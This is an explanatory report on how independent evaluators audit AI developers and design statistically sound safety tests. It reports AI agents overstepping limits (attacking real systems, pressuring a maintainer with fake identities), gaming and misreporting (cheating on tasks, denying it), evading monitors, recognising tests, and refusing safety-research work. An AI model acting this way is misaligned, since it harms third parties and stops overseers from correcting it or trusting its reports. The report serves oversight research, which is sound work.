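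The day before the first visit, METR had published its view of what a full investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Six days at OpenAI were enough to produce a detailed account of what the agents did, but not to answer either question. A regulator would also learn little from those six days about deployed products. The experiments included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, but nobody measured how often it would behave like this for customers.

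OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. They admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions. But they state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides the main finding.

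Researchers had less freedom in another review at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how the company monitors its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort, on laptops that never left the premises. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get past its restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

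OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. The company says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only group in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk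 teams.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The lowest tier doesn't meet that standard because its members have to ask before publishing.

METR's team can't see details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it. This exclusion is significant because, in the four-company report, METR relied partly on such details to decide how far it could trust the models' written reasoning.

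On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the lab's terms in detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's.

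| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether training encouraged subversion, whether it has occurred, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff contact | Staff can talk to the team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
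| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | One report; no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can say whether it finds a redaction justified | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

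Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bad rule. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI was about to launch, the public would not hear about it from Transluce before the release. The ban does have an advantage for a regulator of deployed products, because everything Transluce publishes will concern models that people can use.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

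Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and welcomes it as such. However, a regulator shouldn't count help with debugging as an independent check on the developer.

Redactions can matter even when evaluators are free to disclose them. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic's AI systems are speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed that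 the report was missing some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but have to take METR's word for what it shows.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the company has fallen well short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the evaluators' access is very narrow and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

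Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in credible groups without being forced to, but he agrees that it hasn't met the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

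The critics are right about the promise, but narrow access doesn't undermine every assessment. Transluce can judge whether a set of tests is good without reading Slack messages. Apollo's job is harder because it will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the employees best placed to contradict that claim may not be on the approved list.

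Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under similar terms at the invented provider, an evaluator who heard that the logs left out voice conversations would have to find proof or ask the provider to confirm it. The rule is partly reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken. But asking for confirmation reveals that somebody talked, and if the approved list is short, the company can probably guess who. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

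### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues identify seven things for developers and evaluators to settle: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind both sides, what they publish, and whom they alert to serious problems.

They recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and whether models behave as intended throughout their existence. A regulator concerned with a public chatbot would examine other subjects, such as whether the logs are complete, how the filters have changed, and how the published figure was calculated.

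Evaluators can gather information from computer systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see whatever an employee doing similar work would see, and want developers to give a specific reason for refusing any request beyond that. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the evaluators can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined.

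METR made its own proposals in October. According to Mother Jones, it wants evaluators who experiment on unreleased models to ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. CNA reports that METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would make the most difference at a company with an approved list, because employees could raise a problem without their managers knowing who raised it.

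An assessment can last for a fixed or flexible period, or continue indefinitely. Visits can take place when it suits the developer, at regular intervals, after an incident or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Their main reason is that developers' systems change quickly. OpenAI, for instance, was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it. Evaluators already on site can also investigate an incident sooner, because they know the systems and have signed the contracts.

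Evaluators and developer staff who share an office for years may become reluctant to embarrass one another, and Charnock and colleagues' recommendations do not remove this risk. A regulator could rotate its evaluators, but each newcomer would have to learn the systems again.

Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work starts. They mention exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous developers. Such a clause would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, as METR's four participants could. A regulator that has to accept one should at least insist on announcing every withdrawal.

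What the public sees can range from nothing to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, including the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet dealt with. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The summary of the July monitoring review at OpenAI fell well short of this, though Apollo's and Transluce's terms come closer.

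Evaluators who find something serious need to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be formally accountable for the company's response, that unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and that the developer publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. Transluce can already take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings without redactions.

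As embedded assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues would involve the government in particularly serious cases that other mechanisms have failed to resolve. That is too late for a regulator with a duty to protect users. If an evaluator finds that a chatbot's self-harm filter has stopped working, the regulator should hear about it the same day.

These recommendations draw on two short assessments and practice in other industries, not on a comparison of embedded and remote teams testing the same system. Charnock and colleagues' view that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one.

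### How far the comparison with banks holds

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they harm the public. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect.

Evaluators inside an AI company could work under conditions similar to those of bank inspectors. Charnock and colleagues explain that when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank has to provide a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. AI companies could also copy the banking rules on changing jobs. In the United States, certain senior examiners have to wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

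The main difference from bank supervision is who chooses the evaluators. A regulator assigns examiners to a bank whether or not the bank wants them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and negotiated what METR could see and publish. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. That was a good outcome, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement if METR became too critical, while a bank can't operate without accepting examiners.

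Staffing also differs. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the comparison with bank supervision works against Anthropic. He says large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view, since three people couldn't read the records of a single incident.

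METR has one advantage over bank supervisors because it can publish its findings, while they usually keep findings about individual banks confidential. But METR can only recommend that Anthropic fix a problem, whereas a supervisor can order a bank to fix one.

For the chatbot, the regulator could combine the two arrangements. It would use its own legal powers to send in evaluators, as a bank supervisor does, and let them publish their findings, as METR can. The provider would supply the office and computers, and could ask the regulator to keep trade secrets out of the published findings. The provider would not choose the evaluators, the staff they interview or the conversations they score.

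## Designing, running and scoring the tests

The regulator now has evaluators, legal powers and access to the chatbot and its logs. To check the provider's 1-in-1,000 claim, the evaluators must decide what counts as unsafe, which conversations to use, which settings to test and how many conversations to run. Reasonable people could make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

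### Defining an unsafe answer

The provider's definition of an unsafe answer covers the obvious cases, such as ignoring the disclosure. But if the chatbot gives a hotline number and refuses to say anything else, one clinician may think it has ignored the disclosure, while another may find the reply cold but safe.

Refusals also complicated a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and reported the results in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models often refused to do the work. These refusals made the models less useful, and evaluators who recorded only "sabotage" or "no sabotage" would have missed the problem.

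Several clinicians can find such gaps in the definition by scoring the same few hundred replies separately and then discussing their disagreements. The evaluators write the decisions into a scoring guide, with examples, and try it on new replies. Some disagreements will remain, so the guide also needs a rule for settling them, such as a majority vote of three clinicians.

The guide must also define what the evaluators count. The provider's claim is about conversations, so a conversation counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe reply. If the average conversation contains 20 replies, a provider that counted replies instead could report a rate of about 1 in 20,000 for the same chatbot. The regulator should settle these definitions before anyone sees a result, because afterwards everyone will know which side each definition favours.

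### Building the test population

The verdict can depend on the mix of test conversations. Suppose the chatbot answers unsafely in 0.2 of every 1,000 conversations where the user makes a plain disclosure, and in 10 of every 1,000 where the user only hints. If hints make up 5% of disclosures, the overall rate is 0.69 in 1,000 and the provider's claim is true, but if they make up 10%, the rate is 1.18 in 1,000 and the claim is false.

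If evaluators guess the share of hints, their result is therefore also a guess. They can instead estimate the share from a random sample of the provider's logs that includes conversations the classifier did not flag. Clinicians identify the disclosures in the sample and record how each user expressed the thought, in which language, and how far into the conversation. The evaluators then write test conversations in the same proportions. They can include extra conversations with hints to learn more about the cases that go wrong most often, as long as they weight the results back to the real proportions.

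OpenAI drew on real use in a similar way to test its coding agent, Codex. Its system card (a report that a developer publishes with a new model) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about 0.6 and 1.3 flags per 1,000 tasks. Even with so many tasks, the 95% interval for Astra's rate runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 per 1,000. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably don't use Codex the way its customers do.

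The wording of test messages matters as well as their topic. AISI reported in April 2026 that users' phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. A clinician who writes 500 test messages will tend to use full sentences, while many real users will type fragments and slang, or write in a second language. One of AISI's newer tests, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI, uses the kinds of wording real users do, in five languages and in speech as well as text.

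Even a good test population covers only what its designers included. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

### Fixing the configuration

The evaluators should record everything that could affect an answer: the model version, the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the memory settings, the app or website, and the age and location on each test account. They should leave the safeguards on. The provider may update the chatbot during testing, so the evaluators can repeat a small, fixed set of conversations every day and compare the answers. If the answers change suddenly, they shouldn't pool the results from before and after the change.

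Small changes to a test's instructions can greatly change the results. In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of a security test. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) with the earlier wording and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) with the stricter wording. Each rate describes the model's behaviour under one set of instructions, so neither is its "real" rate.

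Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a conversation. AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. For the chatbot, the equivalent is a limit on messages. If evaluators end every conversation after ten messages, they will miss any fault that appears only after an hour of conversation.

### How many conversations to run

If the chatbot answers unsafely with probability p in each conversation, it gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent conversations safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators want such a clean result to be unlikely for a chatbot that misses the target. By convention, "unlikely" means 5%, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

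n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the full formula gives 2,995 conversations and the shortcut gives 3,000.

If the evaluators do find unsafe answers, they need more conversations to support the same claim.

| Most unsafe answers allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000 passes |
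|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 76% |

If a chatbot's true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would pass each of the four tests about 5% of the time. But the tests differ greatly in how often a good chatbot would fail them. A chatbot twice as safe as the provider claims would fail the smallest test 78% of the time. Failing a small test is therefore weak evidence against the provider, and a provider that believes its own figure should want a large test.

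The evaluators have to pick a row before they start. Suppose they run 3,000 conversations, find one unsafe answer, extend the test to 4,750, find another and extend it again to 6,300. Each extension gives the chatbot another chance to pass, so a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Some newer methods let evaluators stop early without this error. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps sampling where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind it, reports that the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items, each run ten times. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv and colleagues, 2026) reports an 80% saving on a different benchmark, with a confidence interval 2.5 percentage points wide.

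An interval that wide is fine for ranking models, but its width is 25 times the rate the provider claims. The savings for the chatbot would probably be much smaller, because rare events take many trials to measure with any method. *Knowing When to Stop* describes its method as more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most, and measuring rare failures requires the same caution.

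The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the evaluators write 300 scenarios and run each ten times. They have 3,000 conversations, but if the chatbot handles a scenario well once, it will probably handle it well again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten repeats and r = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. Finding no failures would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5.5 in 1,000. Rewording a scenario ten times adds a bit more information than repeating it unchanged, but the versions are still related.

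Running more conversations can't make up for a gap in the test population. If the evaluators left out teenagers, even 30,000 conversations without a failure would not show how the model behaves with teenagers.

### Tools for running the tests

Evaluators use a test harness to automate a test of 3,000 conversations. This software sends each message to the chatbot, records the reply and passes the finished conversation on for scoring. AISI built a popular harness called Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024 and which CAISI also uses. Evaluators have to connect the harness to the provider's product rather than to the bare model.

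A harness can also produce false results without anyone noticing. If the provider's servers are busy and return a blank reply, an automated judge may mark the reply as safe. Evaluators should rerun such conversations and report how many there were.

Faults in the test environment can change what a test measures. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its evaluators had made hard to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that a router fault let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The test therefore shows what the models can do from inside, and AISI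 plans to test them from both inside and outside next time. The number of runs was also small, and 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Other faults have affected people outside the test. OpenAI (2026) describes hacking tests in which Irregular, one of its outside evaluators, told the models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

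**Simulated users.** A fixed script can't respond to what the chatbot says, so evaluators often have another model play the user. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an "auditor" model plays the user and invents the surrounding situation, and a judge model scores the conversation. The website Nexairi reports that Souly and colleagues built their sabotage test on Petri.

A model playing a suicidal user may disclose too early, write too clearly or accept the chatbot's advice too quickly. Its safety training may also make it less likely to play the part. Evaluators can compare its messages with real users' messages in the logs, for example by asking clinicians to guess which is which. They should also vary who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that Transluce found models' answers changed depending on who the user appeared to be, though the effects were small on average.

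The simulated user's replies can cause the behaviour evaluators are trying to measure. In AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor would presumably have said no, so AISI's script may account for some of the attacks.

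**Transcript analysis.** A pass rate doesn't show why a test went wrong, so evaluators also examine the transcripts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that an agent's transcript contains the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, and every tool use with its result. Transluce, which built a tool called Docent to search transcripts, says a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Docent can find broken tasks and cases where the agent tried to use software that was missing. Inspect Scout is a similar tool, which Meridian Labs says can detect misconfigured environments and refusals, among other things.

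CAISI uses AI reviewers to look for cheating because its staff couldn't read every transcript. Anthropic used AI review on a much larger scale after its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. It first scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because a scan that caught half of all incidents would still catch all four known ones 1 time in 16, and its designers presumably knew what those four looked like.

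### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge can score thousands of conversations overnight, but it will miss some unsafe answers and flag some safe ones. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of safe conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of unsafe conversations is p, the judge correctly flags a share ps and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)(1 − c). The total share it flags, q, is therefore

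q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3% of conversations. The true rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%, so nearly two thirds of the flags are false positives.

The correction works reasonably well at rates like that, but it fails for a claim of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 conversations would contain about 3 unsafe ones. The judge would correctly flag 2 or 3 of these and wrongly flag 2% of the 2,997 safe ones, which is about 60, for a total of about 63. If the chatbot gave no unsafe answers, the judge would still flag about 60. Chance alone can move the total by 15 in either direction, so nobody could tell a chatbot that gives no unsafe answers from one that gives them at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

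Clinicians therefore have to read all the flagged conversations, a manageable sixty or so rather than 3,000. If they classify every flag correctly, their review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the unsafe answers the judge missed. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches only nine tenths of unsafe answers, so the evaluators need about 3,330 conversations with no confirmed unsafe answer.

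Those figures are only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. To estimate it, the evaluators need a separate set of answers that clinicians have already judged unsafe. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations won't help much, since almost all of them will be safe. If the judge catches 90 out of 100 unsafe answers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The set should also resemble the chatbot's real mistakes. A judge that catches 95% of blatant failures but only 60% of bad replies to hints will be least reliable on hints, where the chatbot is likely to perform worst.

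Inspect Scout lets evaluators check its scanners against examples that people have labelled. AISI has also published a statistical framework with which evaluators can assess an automated judge's reliability while answering their main research question, so they would not have to treat the judge's error rates as known.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's tests in July 2026 show how much a simple percentage can leave out. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The team found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it.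 The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from nine runs of Mythos 5, and the other two from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small counts.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
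| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, so it does not describe any one of them. It would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. This could not have happened if AISI had run Sol by itself.

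Some of the tasks were also faulty. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistakes don't fully explain the misbehavior.

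The result is very weak evidence of how often the released products do such things. AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking and given the agents open internet access, and nobody can buy the models in that configuration. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this setup attacked real targets. The rate for ordinary customers is probably much lower, but none of the 122 runs used the ordinary configuration, so they can't establish that.

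The runs prove that the behaviour is possible. One confirmed case refutes a claim that a model never does something, even if the test conditions were unusual, provided the claim covers those conditions.

AISI followed up on this incident in September with simulations that didn't touch live systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Sol's rate is well within the wide interval from July. The filters were off again, and AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have been aware they were in a simulation.

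### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three results from one set of runs. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

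Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). If those attempts count as successes, the estimate rises to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

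Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and METR had no other data for them.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but this outside evaluation rested partly on the developer's own results.

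A score that counts cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, which is what a company should mostly care about if it wants to use the model as a programmer. Counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring what the model can achieve by any means, though a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work.

Definitions of cheating vary. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit to cheating when AISI questioned them, so evaluators can't settle doubtful cases by asking the model.

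The choice of severity threshold, like the choice of scoring rule, can change how much a model appears to have improved. In the Codex simulation, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two models received almost the same number of flags at the two lower levels. Counting only serious flags therefore shows a large improvement, while counting all flags shows little.

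The chatbot's evaluators will face this problem when clinicians disagree. Suppose they run 7,000 independent conversations and find 2 that every clinician calls unsafe and 10 on which the clinicians disagree. The result supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 if the disputed conversations count as safe, but if they count as unsafe, the estimate is 1.7 in 1,000 and the claim fails. Discarding them has almost the same effect as counting them as safe, because it leaves 2 unsafe conversations out of 6,990. The regulator should choose one of these rules before the test starts and publish the results under all three.

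## When a model behaves differently because it is being tested

AISI warned that the models in its September simulations may have detected that they were in a simulation. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model detects that it is probably being tested. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would with a user, the test conversations don't represent ordinary ones, however well the evaluators chose them.

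Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, it can fail only in the other 20%, so evaluators measure a failure rate of 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%, while the rate for users is still 1%.

Running more test conversations narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the bias. If the invented chatbot behaved this way and gave real users an unsafe answer in 3 of every 1,000 disclosures, a test of 100,000 conversations would find about 60 unsafe answers. The 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.77 in 1,000, so the regulator would confidently confirm a claim that is wrong by a factor of three.

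The evaluators can't simply multiply their result by five, because they don't know how many tests the model recognised, or whether, or by how much, it behaved better in those tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the request appears to have no real consequences, in which case the test makes the model look worse than it is.

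It helps to separate three claims, because people often cite evidence for one as if it proved another. The claims are that a model can tell tests from real use, that its reasoning mentions being tested, and that recognizing a test changes what it does.

### Whether models can tell

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning in those transcripts for statements that the model was facing an alignment test (a test of whether it follows its developer's intentions) and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

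| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

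GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the tests, but its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Smaller models also rely on format to recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open-weight models a similar task. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose. Some real requests looked like benchmark questions, and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. Evaluators can therefore remove some of the signs of a test by making their messages look less like an exam.

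### Whether they say so

Apollo Research and OpenAI published stress tests for scheming in September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by Apollo's head, describes how the two organizations compared an early and a late version of an experimental model from the same reinforcement learning run. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 2% of tests for the early version and 20.6% for the late one. In a separate, short training run meant to reduce scheming, the researchers removed every example that mentioned evaluation, and awareness still increased.

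Later measurements vary a lot between models. In AISI's sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of testing in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The tests differed, so these figures don't form a trend, but they are high enough to cause practical problems. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the organisation declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) explains that Apollo considered the results unreliable because the model mentioned testing so often.

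A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Heidari and her colleagues collected 3,000 replies from each of six open-weight models to prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. But the models' activations distinguished benchmark prompts from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The strength of this internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction in the activations predicted mentions about as well.

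### Whether it changes what they do

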